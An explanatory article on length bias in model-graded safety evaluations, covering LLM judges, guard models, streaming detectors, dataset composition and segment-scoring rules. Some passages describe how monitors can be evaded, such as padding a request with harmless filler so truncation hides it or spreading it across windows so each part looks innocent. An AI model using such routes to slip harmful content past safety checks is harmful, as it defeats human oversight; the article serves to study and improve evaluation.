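# Length bias in model-graded safety evaluations and safety datasets

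## What risk labels measure and how response length can mislead

A safety evaluation has length bias when the length of a response changes its verdict even though the relevant content is the same. The verdict comes from a grader, a model or rule that assigns a severity score or a risk label such as "harmful" or "safe". Developers of large language models (LLMs) use graders because testing produces more output than people can read. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmarks, automated red-teaming (the search for prompts that make a model misbehave) and the filters around deployed models all depend on graders.

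Refusals of dangerous requests are usually a sentence or two long, while responses that comply may run to several pages. Length therefore correlates with harm in many collections of responses, and a grader that partly tracks length can look accurate on them.

### From prompt to reported rate

A model-graded safety evaluation starts with a set of harmful requests. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026), a study of why models lose their safety training, uses 520 prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions. The model under test responds to each prompt. A grader then receives the prompt and the response, and scores the response from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). The reported harmful rate is the percentage of responses that score 3 or higher.

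The grader is often an LLM judge, a general model working from written grading instructions. The main alternative is a guard model, a classifier trained to flag harmful prompts or responses, such as Llama Guard or WildGuard. With an LLM judge, the grading instructions can themselves make scores depend on length. Zhang and colleagues also applied an adapted form of StrongREJECT, a published rubric for grading whether a response refuses and how convincing and specific it is. Their formula was (1 − f)(s + c)/10, where f is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are specificity and convincingness on a scale from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, a vague and unconvincing attempt 0.2, and a detailed expert answer 1. Longer answers will tend to score higher on this rubric because it takes more words to be specific. This is mostly appropriate, since detailed instructions are more useful to someone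 who means harm.

Refusal means declining a request, and compliance means carrying it out. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests whose responses a grader counts as harmful. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the grader flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it flags. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn harmful item scores above a randomly drawn safe one, so 0.5 is chance level. Unlike the other measures, AUROC doesn't require a cut-off between "harmful" and "safe".

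Suppose a model answers ten harmful requests, and careful human readers decide that four of the answers are harmful. A grader scores each answer between 0 and 1 and flags everything above 0.5.

| Response | Words | Harmful? | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 400 | Yes | 0.9 | Yes |
| Detailed instructions | 350 | Yes | 0.8 | Yes |
| Detailed instructions | 300 | Yes | 0.7 | Yes |
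| One dangerous fact, tersely put | 60 | Yes | 0.3 | No |
| Long explanation of why the request is dangerous | 320 | No | 0.6 | Yes |
| Five brief refusals | 12–20 each | No | 0.1–0.2 | No |

The ASR is 4 out of 10, or 40%. This equals the true share of harmful answers only because the grader's two mistakes cancel out. The grader's TPR is 3 out of 4 (75%) and its FPR is 1 out of 6 (17%). The harmful answer has the higher score in 23 of the 24 possible pairs of one harmful and one safe answer, so the AUROC is 0.96.

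Ranking the answers by word count alone gives an AUROC of 0.92, because the harmful answer is longer in 22 of the 24 pairs. A predictor that sees only the number of words or tokens is called a length-only baseline, and here it comes close to the grader. Both of the grader's mistakes were also on answers where length and harm disagree. It missed the short harmful answer and flagged the long safe one. Ten answers can't establish that the grader was following length, but a reader who saw only its score of 0.96 would have no reason to suspect it.

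The reported rate of harmful responses depends on the grader as well as the model. If p is the true share of harmful responses, a grader with true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR flags a share of p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. Eiras and colleagues ran four open graders on the same 100 responses, half of them harmful by the majority vote of three human annotators. WildGuard had a TPR of 0.98 and an FPR of 0.12, so it flagged 55% of the responses. ShieldGemma had a TPR of 0.50 and an FPR of 0.10, so it flagged 30%. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) make the same point about published attack results in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. Those results also vary with the number of attempts an attacker gets and with the rest of the protocol.

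### Three routes from length to a risk label

Long responses may be labeled harmful more often because they contain more harmful content. Working instructions for a harmful task take more words than a hint, and a grader that labels the instructions as more harmful has labeled them correctly.

The data can also create a link between length and risk labels. People who assemble a safety dataset need safe examples, and refusals are the easiest to get. Refusals are short and similar to one another. When Zhang and colleagues gave 1,000 harmful instructions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, half of the responses opened with "I cannot provide information". If the safe half of a dataset consists of such refusals and the harmful half consists of full answers, length alone almost separates the two. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) describes the same problem with apologies. If 80% of the safe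 items in a human-labelled set contain an apology, high agreement between a grader and the human labels cannot show whether the grader recognises safety or merely recognises apologies. The same argument applies if the safe items are short. I call this length confounding, meaning a link between length and risk labels in a dataset that lets length stand in for harm.

Finally, the grader may make more mistakes on long text. The simplest case is a streaming detector, which scores a response as the model produces it and flags it as soon as the score crosses a threshold. *TRACE* (2026), which introduces one such detector, notes that a longer response has more opportunities to cross the threshold. This can raise both the TPR and the FPR. On the S-Eval dataset, most false positives from the two detectors compared were in the longest fifth of the safe responses. If each passage of a safe text independently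 had a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, a text of five passages would trigger one about 5% of the time, and a text of fifty passages about 39% of the time. Real passages are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

These routes can operate at the same time. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that longer harm-related answers generally scored higher, partly because they were more detailed and partly because a lenient grader gave credit for keywords even when they appeared out of context.

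### Length as confounded variable and as mediator

A causal diagram helps to distinguish these routes. Arrows run from the model's decision to refuse or comply to both the length of the response and its harmful content, because a refusal is both short and harmless. Another arrow runs from harmful content to the grader's label. With only these arrows, length and label still correlate, although length has no effect on the label. The decision is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate when neither affects the other. The way the data was collected can also be a confounder, for instance when the harmful items come from one source with long texts and the safe items from another with short ones.

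Length bias in the strict sense is a direct causal effect of length on the label. Padding a response changes its verdict only if that effect exists. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation between length and harm score that seems to occur without it. Among 998 responses that a grader had classed as refusals, the longer ones received somewhat higher harm scores (r = 0.208). But 96.3% of these refusals had the safest possible score, so the correlation depends on fewer than 40 responses. Refusals from a model trained to explain itself averaged 71 words, against 17 for a model trained on a fixed refusal, and both groups had a mean harm score of 1.09. When the researchers gave the judge a terse refusal and a padded but empty one for the same prompts, both got the safest score. This is decent evidence that padding doesn't change this judge's scores for plain refusals, but it doesn't show how padding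 affects the score of a harmful answer.

Length can also be a mediator, a variable through which a cause works. Suppose two models both comply with a request, one briefly and one at length. If the second gives more usable steps because it writes more, the choice of model affects length, length affects the amount of harmful detail, and that detail affects the label. Holding length fixed would remove a real difference in harm. A plot of length against risk labels may look the same whether length is a mediator or only shares a cause with harm, so the plot alone is not enough to decide what to correct.

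### What quality grading found

Concern about length began in quality grading, where a judge typically picks the better of two answers to an ordinary question. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues, and separately Saito and colleagues, reported that LLM judges favoured longer answers, a tendency often called verbosity bias. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant object that some of the early experiments, including Zheng and colleagues', lengthened answers in ways that could also change their quality, so the judges may have had a good reason for their choice.

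That objection is hard to avoid. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes the usual test, rewriting an answer in more words without adding information, and notes that the rewrite may also change the answer's fluency or style. Comparing answers that are naturally long or short avoids the rewriting, but those answers may not be equally good.

A more recent measurement shows how much depends on definitions. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MTalk-Bench*, a benchmark for models that converse in speech, had humans and LLM judges choose between two spoken answers. They took the percentage of pairs that the longer answer won and subtracted the percentage that the shorter one won. Their text sets a length bias of 17.3 points for LLM judges against 12.9 for humans. The full results are less tidy:

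| Evaluator | Longer answer won (%) | Shorter answer won (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 56.5 | 43.5 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1 | 42.9 | 14.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 52.0 | 48.0 | 4.1 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6 | 41.4 | 17.3 |

The 17.3 figure is for one judge, Qwen-Omni-Turbo. Gemini-2.5-pro favoured longer answers much less than the humans did, and the average across the three models is 11.9, slightly below the human figure. The 95% intervals for humans (53.6 to 59.3% of pairs won by the longer answer) and Qwen-Omni-Turbo (56.7 to 60.6%) overlap, so sampling error could explain the difference between them. More importantly, the gap does not control for answer quality. If the longer answers were better on the whole, even a perfect judge would choose them more often. The gap therefore doesn't show that judges preferred these answers because of their length.

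Other work has used stricter comparisons. *AudioJudge* (2025) looked only at pairs of spoken answers that had been rated as ties, and every model it tested still tended to prefer the longer one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as a judge's accuracy when the correct answer is the longer one minus its accuracy when the correct answer is the shorter one. A judge that is right 80% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second has a bias of +15 points, and a judge that is always right has a bias of zero, however often the correct answer is the longer one. Researchers have also tried to separate the effect of length from other causes of a preference. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits a win rate into desirability and information mass, and the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a ranking of chat models,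 applies a statistical correction.

Human ratings are an imperfect standard for comparison because people can favor longer answers too. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual answers, found that both humans and LLM judges slightly favored longer answers, humans a little more so. Figures from speech also do not transfer directly to text. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), extra length raised ratings about 40% more for written answers than for spoken ones. Judges' explanations do not help much in detecting length bias. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) varied the richness or length of spoken answers, and the judges' written reasons mentioned length in at most 3% of cases.

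### Why the direction can reverse in safety grading

In quality grading, both answers normally attempt the task, and the longer one may look more thorough. In safety grading, the short answer is often a refusal, and a grader should penalise thoroughness in carrying out a harmful request. A grader's preference for detail could therefore raise the risk score of a longer answer. The extra words can also be warnings and disclaimers, which may make the same harmful content sound careful and lower its score.

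Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether length affects the safety judgements of 11 LLM judges. They had a model rewrite responses at greater length with the same meaning, then asked each judge which version was safer. The right answer was always a tie. Seven judges leaned against the longer version, three leaned towards it and one was neutral, with net preferences ranging from 25 points against it to 8 points in favour. The preference for longer responses known from quality grading therefore mostly did not appear, and where length had an effect, it usually made a response look slightly less safe. The direction of the effect depended on which words were added. Putting an apology in front of a response also makes it longer, but this shifted most judges strongly towards the longer version, by as much as 98%.

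The effect also depends on the grader. Eiras and colleagues had a model retell responses as stories, and human annotators agreed that the labels should stay the same. The share of harmful responses that went unflagged rose by 24 percentage points for one grader and 20 for another, while Llama Guard flagged more of the safe ones. The rewrites changed style without controlling for length, so they are only indirect evidence about length. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that a change of tone barely affects most judges but strongly affects a few.

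Implementation details can also determine the direction of length bias. In their rubric-based checks, Zhang and colleagues gave the grader at most the first 4,000 characters of each response. Harmful material after that point could not affect the score, so a response with a long harmless opening could be rated safe only because the harmful part was cut off.

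## How risk labels come to follow length in safety datasets

Length and risk labels can correlate in a dataset even if every label is correct, because the safe and harmful groups contain different kinds of responses. The direction of the correlation depends mostly on what the safe group contains.

### Refusals, benign answers and the sign of the link

When a dataset contains only harmful requests, the safe responses are refusals. If these refusals are short, the dataset's composition makes length alone nearly enough to separate them from the harmful answers.

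The picture changes if a researcher adds benign requests, as safety datasets often do so that a model trained on them stays useful. A helpful answer to a benign request is safe, and it may well be longer than a harmful answer. Let R, B and H be the average lengths of refusals, benign answers and harmful answers, and let r be the share of refusals in the safe group. The harmful group is then longer on average by

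H − [rR + (1 − r)B].

If benign answers are the longest and refusals the shortest, the safe and harmful groups have the same mean length at r = (B − H)/(B − R). The harmful group is longer on average above that share and shorter below it. The table assumes that every refusal has 20 words, every harmful answer 300 and every benign answer 400. The last column is the AUROC of a predictor that treats longer responses as more harmful.

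| Refusals in the safe group | Average length of safe group | Harmful minus safe | AUROC of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | +280 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 210 | +90 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 305 | −5 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 400 | −100 | 0.00 |

The harmful answers are identical in all four rows, and only the safe group changes. The second row is the most misleading because its AUROC is 0.50, as if length and harm were unrelated, even though every harmful answer has 300 words and no safe response does. A trained classifier could learn that middle-length responses are harmful. A length-only baseline that tests only whether longer responses are more harmful can therefore miss a strong link.

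### What the safe group contains in practice

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) describes a human-labelled collection of 1,250 prompts and their responses. Trained annotators wrote the prompts at different levels of severity, sent each to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1, and labelled the prompt and the response separately. The paper's counts imply that 854 prompts were harmful and 396 were not. Only 141 responses (11.28%) were harmful. Of the 1,109 safe responses, 745 (roughly two thirds) came from harmful prompts and 364 from benign ones.

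The annotators' relevance ratings show, however, that short, generic refusals were rare in the safe group. A generic refusal received the lowest rating, 1, while a refusal that explained itself and offered a safe alternative received the highest, 3. Only 2.5% of the safe responses received a 1, and 91.1% received a 3. The stock refusals that Zhang and colleagues collected from Llama-3-8B-Instruct may not be typical of other models. An explained refusal takes more words, which raises R and narrows the gap between the groups.

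A lower rate of harmful responses can also weaken the correlation. If refusals with explanations average 150 words and harmful answers average 300, with a standard deviation of 100 words in both groups, the correlation between length and label is 0.60 when half of the responses are harmful. It falls to 0.31 when 5% are harmful, although the difference in average length is still 150 words. Correlations are therefore hard to compare between datasets with different rates of harmful responses.

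Datasets for safety training can contain more benign prompts than harmful ones. *SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces one for reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before the final answer. They started with 12,500 prompts in each of four groups: plain harmful, plain benign, adversarial harmful and adversarial benign. A reasoning model, R1-70B, responded five times to every prompt, and the researchers kept a prompt only if Llama Guard classed all five responses as safe. The final dataset has 40,000 prompts with one safe response each, and 22,112 of the prompts (55%) are benign.

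This kind of filtering can itself change the mix. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *THINKSAFE* that if a model responds safely to a prompt with probability a, the prompt passes a five-response filter with probability a⁵. A benign prompt with a = 0.98 passes about 90% of the time, while a harmful prompt with a = 0.70 passes only about 17% of the time. The filter therefore removes many of the harmful prompts that the model sometimes answers, along with their refusals, which shifts the safe group towards ordinary answers.

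Lee and colleagues reused the SafeChain prompts but generated responses differently. They told the model to refuse the harmful prompts, let it answer the benign ones normally, and kept the responses that Llama Guard accepted. Their safe examples are a mix of refusals and full answers. The full answers are probably longer, though the difference may be modest because even the refusals include a reasoning trace. In one variant, they deleted the reasoning from only the refusals, which made them shorter. Combining such a collection with brief harmful answers from elsewhere could produce a dataset in which longer responses are safer.

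### Evidence from model responses

Jiang and colleagues also compared the lengths of safe and unsafe responses, testing 12 reasoning models on 310 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and 250 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak. Their histograms show that unsafe responses tended to contain more tokens than safe ones, and some were extremely long. They give no averages, so the size of the difference is unclear.

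The labels in this comparison came from Llama Guard, which the researchers chose because it agreed with human labels more often than three alternatives did. It matched them on 88.2% of 272 responses, after the researchers had dropped another 88 as too ambiguous to label. That overall accuracy doesn't show whether Llama Guard makes more mistakes on long responses, so some of the difference in the histograms could come from the grader. Differences between models could also contribute. The share of safe responses on StrongREJECT ranged from 19.2% for the smallest model to 97.1% for QwQ, and any comparison that pools such models will partly reflect how long each one's responses usually are.

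With reasoning models, the link between length and harm can also depend on which text the grader sees. Jiang and colleagues graded the reasoning and the final answer separately and found that 22.4% of responses to StrongREJECT combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer. Such a response may count as long and harmful if the grader sees the whole text, but as short and safe if it sees only the answer.

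The researchers then changed the amount of reasoning directly by forcing models to skip it, replace it with one short sentence, or continue it well past its normal end. The table shows the share of safe responses on StrongREJECT for two of the models.

| Reasoning | R1-7B (% safe) | R1-70B (% safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.4 | 55.3 |
| None | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| One short sentence | 94.2 | 99.7 |
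| Extended | 42.2 | 86.9 |

Extended reasoning was safer than normal reasoning for both models, and much safer for R1-70B, which is evidence that harm doesn't always increase with length. The results are weaker evidence about the effect of length itself, because the experiment doesn't isolate it. Skipping the reasoning removes a place where harmful text could appear, and it may also change whether the model refuses.

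Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *HAUNTATTACK*, a study of attacks on reasoning models, that response length alone doesn't determine harm, which depends instead on whether the model recognises the malicious intent. For models in the DeepSeek-R1 series, they compared average response length with the average risk score from an LLM judge, on a scale from 0 to 10. Under some attacks, stronger models wrote longer responses and received higher risk scores, but under others they received lower scores and sometimes wrote less.

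I find this argument plausible because a model that recognises the intent will usually refuse. But the comparison uses averages for a handful of models, and the researchers did not measure recognition separately. Averages can also hide a link between length and risk, since longer responses could be riskier within every attack even if the attack with the longest responses had a low average risk.

### An early result from reward models

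Comparing responses to the same prompt rules out differences between prompts as an explanation for the result. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Long Way to Go* for reward models, which score responses so that developers can train a language model to produce higher-scoring ones. They generated eight responses to each prompt, calculated the correlation between length and reward within each batch, and averaged the correlations across prompts.

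For three reward models trained to score helpfulness, the correlations between response length and reward were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. For a reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data, the correlation was about −0.3, so it generally scored longer responses as more harmful. Training a language model on the helpfulness rewards made its responses longer, but training on the harmlessness reward did not.

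Singhal and colleagues suggest that the correlation is negative because short responses, such as refusals, are often harmless. This is the composition effect within a single prompt, where some of the eight responses refuse and others comply. They did not test this explanation, for example by recalculating the correlation without the refusals. The reward model chose the correct response in only 68% of held-out pairs, against 50% for guessing. The correlation of −0.3 therefore describes the scores of a fairly inaccurate grader, and the correlation with actual harm could be stronger or weaker.

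### Long conversations

Length can correlate with harm for reasons other than short refusals. In *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024) studied Anthropic's red-teaming dataset of about 40,000 conversations in which people tried to obtain harmful output. They measured only the user's side of each conversation, so their measure excludes the model's refusals. They compared the fifth of conversations with the lowest harmlessness scores to the fifth with the highest.

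Harmful conversations had a slightly higher median length than non-harmful ones and included more very long cases, but the lengths of the two groups overlapped heavily. Burden and colleagues suggest that the pattern may arise because some strategies for getting around safety measures need several turns or a long set-up. If so, a user's persistence would contribute to both length and harm.

They also trained a classifier to separate the two groups using only length and "conversational complexity", an estimate of how much information the user's messages contain. The two measures correlated at 0.949, so conversational complexity adds little beyond length. The dataset covers a plain language model and models with three kinds of safety training, and the researchers trained a separate classifier for each.

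| Model type | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 1,401 | 361 | 0.818 |
| Context distillation | 6,211 | 1,385 | 0.737 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 158 | 3,580 | 0.622 |
| Rejection sampling | 22 | 2,467 | 0.455 |

An AUROC of 0.818 is high for a classifier that uses only length. It probably overstates how well length would predict risk labels on the full dataset, because the comparison leaves out the middle 60% of conversations, which are the hardest to classify. The rejection-sampling result is weak evidence because it includes only 22 harmful cases.

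### Pooling sources with different lengths

The same table shows how pooling model types can create a link between length and harm labels. The first two model types supply 98% of the harmful conversations, and the last two supply 78% of the harmless ones, so comparing all harmful conversations with all harmless ones largely means comparing model types. If people wrote longer messages to the first two for any reason, length would separate harmful from harmless conversations in the pooled data. The separate classifiers avoid this problem, and two of them still performed well, so pooling can't be the whole explanation.

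Pooling sources can create a link between prompt length and harm labels. For example, one source might have 1,000 prompts of 100 characters, 20% of them harmful, and another might have 1,000 prompts of 700 characters, 60% of them harmful. Length can't predict harm within either source because all the prompts in it are equally long. In the pooled data, harmful prompts average 550 characters and safe ones 300, and length alone predicts harm with an AUROC of 0.71. If the source with shorter prompts had the higher share of harmful ones, shorter prompts would be more likely to be harmful in the pooled data. Pooling can also cancel or reverse a link that exists within each source.

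Prompt lengths can differ widely between safety datasets. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, compared the prompts in five datasets after removing those of extreme length. Aegis, BeaverTails and AILuminate had median lengths between 55 and 136 characters, while GretelAI and WildGuardMix had medians over 700. GretelAI also put more emphasis on privacy, and WildGuardMix on self-harm. A grader trained on a combination of these datasets could learn to associate length with a type of harm as well as with harm in general.

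These medians describe prompts and are not broken down by risk label, so they show only that a pooling effect is possible. Whether it occurs depends on the share of harmful items that a researcher takes from each source. Because the datasets are open, researchers can easily measure lengths by label in the sample they use. They should measure prompts and responses separately, both within each source and across the whole sample.

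Responses to the same prompts can differ in length depending on their source. For comparison with SafeChain, Jiang and colleagues made a second dataset with the same 40,000 prompts and safe responses from GPT-3.5. That model writes no separate reasoning trace, so its responses are likely to be much shorter than SafeChain's. If a dataset took its harmful responses from a reasoning model and its safe ones from an ordinary chat model, the harmful responses would tend to be longer, largely because of the choice of models. One way to avoid this is to build pairs of harmful and safe items from the same source.

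### Human labels and what graders learn from them

Human annotators could also react to length, but a correlation between length and their labels would not show this, because composition effects could produce the same correlation. Singhal and colleagues trained their harmlessness reward model on human comparisons, so the negative correlation between length and its scores could reflect a correct preference for refusals, annotators' reactions to length, or errors the model introduced.

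To tell these apart, researchers would need to show annotators the same harmful or safe content at different lengths. I think it is an open question whether length biases human safety labels.

A grader can learn a strong length bias from labels that are only weakly linked to length. In WebGPT, a set of human judgements on answers to questions, the preferred answer was the longer one in 55.7% of pairs. Yet the reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on this data gave scores that had a correlation of 0.72 with length, the highest of their three models. When they balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation fell to −0.13, but accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. For RLCD, a set of machine-generated preferences, balancing only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62. These results concern helpfulness, so the numbers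 may not apply to safety graders, but they show that how strongly labels follow length does not reliably predict how strongly the trained model will.

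## How length changes a grader's verdict

Skewed datasets can teach a grader to associate length with harm. Length can also change a verdict because of how the grader combines evidence from different parts of a text. If it checks each part separately and flags the whole text when any part looks harmful, every extra part gives it another chance to wrongly flag a harmless text.

### How false alarms accumulate

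Suppose a grader divides a safe response into n segments and wrongly flags each one with probability f. It labels the whole response harmful if it flags at least one segment. It passes a single segment with probability 1 − f, so if its errors are independent, it passes all n segments with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The false positive rate for the whole response is therefore

FPR = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 1%, as in the earlier example, the FPR is 1% for one segment, 9.6% for ten and 39.5% for fifty. The FPR is close to n × f when n × f is small, so doubling the length of a short safe response roughly doubles its chance of a false alarm.

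The true positive rate also rises with length. If k of the n segments are harmful and the grader detects each of those with probability d, then

TPR = 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

With d = 60%, the grader flags a single harmful segment 60% of the time when it appears on its own. If 49 harmless segments surround it, the grader flags the response 76% of the time, although it is no better at detecting the harmful segment. The extra 16 percentage points come from false alarms on the harmless segments. An evaluation that compares only the final labels counts these flags as correct because the response is harmful, so the grader looks more accurate on long harmful responses than it is.

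### What correlated errors change

Real errors are rarely independent. A safe article about malware may use alarming vocabulary throughout, while a cake recipe never does.

However correlated the false alarms on different segments are, the false positive rate (FPR) for the whole response lies between f, the rate for one segment, and n × f, where n is the number of segments (capped at 100%). For fifty segments with f = 1%, the range is 1% to 50%. The FPR is 1% if the grader flags either every segment of a response or none of them, and 50% if no response gets more than one false alarm.

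A more realistic case is somewhere in between. Suppose 10% of safe responses are about a sensitive topic, and the grader wrongly flags 10% of the segments in those responses and none in the others. The average error rate per segment is still 1%, but the FPR is now 6.5% for ten segments and 9.9% for fifty. It can never exceed 10%, because the other 90% of safe responses are never flagged. More generally, if some responses are more prone to false alarms than others, the FPR grows more slowly with length than the formula predicts from the average error rate.

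An error rate measured on short texts is therefore a poor guide to the false positive rate on long ones. Correlation also makes false alarms cluster in particular kinds of safe response, so an apparent effect of length may partly be an effect of topic.

### Any-flag, maximum and average scoring

The derivation uses an any-flag rule, which flags a response if at least one segment is flagged. A maximum rule gives the whole response the score of its worst segment. With a cut-off, the two rules give the same verdict, because the highest score exceeds the cut-off exactly when at least one segment does. Even without a cut-off, the maximum tends to rise with the number of segments. If segment scores for safe text are independent and normally distributed, the highest of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of fifty is 2.2 above it. A long safe response can therefore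 score higher than an equally harmless short one, which affects AUROC as well as the FPR.

An average rule has the opposite problem. The table shows a hypothetical case in which a harmful segment scores 0.9, and a harmless one normally scores 0.1 but has an independent 1% chance of scoring 0.9 by mistake. The grader flags a response if its overall score exceeds 0.5. For simplicity, the last column leaves out false alarms.

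| Segments | FPR, any-flag or maximum | FPR, average | Average score with one harmful segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.03% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 9.6% | Practically 0% | 0.18 |
| 50 | 39.5% | Practically 0% | 0.12 |

Averaging segment scores almost eliminates false alarms on long safe responses because more than half of the segments would have to trigger one. But it also dilutes a short harmful passage, so two harmless segments beside it are enough to keep the response from being flagged. If the whole response is harmful, the average stays at 0.9 at any length.

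Whether to use the maximum or the average of the segment scores depends on how harm is distributed in the text. A working recipe for a poison makes a response dangerous however much harmless text surrounds it, which is a reason to prefer the maximum. For a quality such as a hostile tone, the average may be closer to a reader's judgment. The rule determines whether length tends to raise or lower the risk score, even if the grader treats each segment the same way.

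### Overlapping windows in HaloGuard

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) introduces a guard model that uses the any-flag rule for long inputs. The model classifies prompts rather than responses, but the same arithmetic applies. It cuts the input into overlapping windows, classifies each separately, and flags the whole input if any window is classified as unsafe. One suggested setting uses 1,024-token windows that advance 512 tokens at a time, so most of the text appears in two windows.

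The guard processes the input in windows so that none of it is truncated. An attacker could otherwise put harmless filler before a harmful request so that the request gets cut off.

Checking a long input in overlapping windows raises the risk of false alarms, by an amount that depends on the window size. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the example of a 10,000-token input, which takes about four windows of 4,096 tokens advancing by 2,048. The smaller window setting would need 19. The smaller of the two HaloGuard models had a false positive rate of 4.3% across seven prompt benchmarks. If that rate applied to each window and errors were independent, the guard would flag a harmless 10,000-token input 16% of the time with four windows and 57% of the time with 19. The real figures are probably lower, because neighbouring windows share half their text, so their errors will be correlated, and because safety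 benchmarks contain many safe prompts that are unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones.

An attacker can also evade this rule by spreading a request over a long input so that each part looks innocent. *HaloGuard 1.0* presents the windows as a defence against this too, but if every window looks safe by itself, none is flagged. Overlap helps only when the parts are close enough to fall within the same window.

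### Long safe responses in streaming detection

Streaming detectors apply similar rules to every token. *TRACE* compares its own detector with an earlier one called Kelp. Both read the internal activations of the model that is writing the response. Kelp's streaming score is a running maximum, the highest probability of harm at any token so far. The TRACE detector estimates a small risk qᵢ at each token and combines these estimates into a cumulative risk:

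Rₜ = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ).

This is the accumulation formula with a separate probability for each token, so the cumulative risk cannot fall as the response continues. At a constant 0.1% per token, it would pass a threshold of 0.5 after 693 tokens even if the response contained nothing harmful.

Training can offset this tendency to assign higher risk to longer responses. The TRACE detector is trained on the label of the complete response, so a high final risk on a long safe response counts as an error, and training lowers the token risks to correct it. Before training, the detector is strongly biased by length. Its starting values make the cumulative risk at the average training length equal to the share of harmful responses. If that share is 50%, a response of twice the average length starts with a risk of 75%.

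Both detectors also produce a verdict at the last token without accumulating scores. The table compares the false positive rates (FPR) of verdicts with and without accumulation at a threshold of 0.5, for three models' responses in two datasets.

| Responses | Kelp, last token (%) | Kelp, running maximum (%) | TRACE, last token (%) | TRACE, cumulative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WildGuard | 2.6 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
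| Qwen3-8B, S-Eval | 9.2 | 10.9 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard | 3.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, S-Eval | 7.7 | 12.2 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| InternLM3-8B, WildGuard | 3.7 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| InternLM3-8B, S-Eval | 3.6 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 4.2 |

Kelp's FPR is higher with the running maximum than with the last-token verdict in all six cases, and more than twice as high in three. A running maximum can't be lower than the last score, so the FPR couldn't have fallen, but the size of the increase shows that the scoring rule matters a great deal. The cumulative rule has a lower FPR than the last-token verdict in five of the six cases, probably because the researchers trained the detector on the cumulative score. Every column uses the same responses, so these comparisons isolate the effect of the scoring rule better than that of length. The Kelp figures come from a reimplementation, and some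 differ from those in the original Kelp paper.

*TRACE* also breaks the results down by length. The researchers sorted harmful and safe responses separately from shortest to longest and divided each group into fifths. They set each detector's threshold to give the highest TPR with an FPR of at most 5% on separate validation data. Across three models, two datasets and five length groups, the TRACE detector had a higher TPR than Kelp in 24 of 30 comparisons and the same TPR in two. Its FPR was lower in 11, equal in 11 and higher in eight. Its TPR advantage was clearest on S-Eval, where Kelp had a higher TPR only on the longest harmful responses from Qwen.

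The concentration of S-Eval false positives in the longest safe responses matters more for length bias, and it can be hard to see from an overall FPR. If a detector has a 5% overall FPR and at least half of its false positives are in the longest fifth of safe responses, the FPR is at least 12.5% in that fifth and about 3% or less in the rest. The counts are small, though. Each model has 467 to 615 safe S-Eval responses in the test set, so a 5% FPR would mean only 23 to 31 false positives.

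This evidence is correlational because the researchers measured length without changing it. Accumulation would produce this concentration, but the longest safe responses may also be harder to classify. When the three models answered the S-Eval prompts whose original responses were safe, between 50% and 85% of the new responses contained a standard refusal phrase. The shorter quintiles may therefore be mostly refusals, which are easy to recognise, while the longest may be mostly full answers on sensitive subjects. For Qwen, the TRACE detector's false positives on the other dataset support this explanation, because they often had the same instructional, educational or fictional framing as harmful responses. A fair test would have to compare long and short safe answers of the same kind.

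Extra length is less likely to help a harmful response escape detection if the detector flags it early. On InternLM's S-Eval responses, the TRACE detector made half of its detections within the first 8.3% of the response, and Kelp made half of its detections within the first 13.7%. For many harmful responses, the text after the detection did not change the verdict.

### Making responses longer without changing their meaning

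Experiments that change length directly give better evidence of a causal effect. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant started with 576 prompts on child sexual abuse, other sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. They collected 2,303 pairs of responses from five models, with human judgements of which response in each pair was safer. Their 11 judges came from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families. Command R also produced the longer versions of the responses. The researchers read the rewrites to check their quality but did not report how much longer they were.

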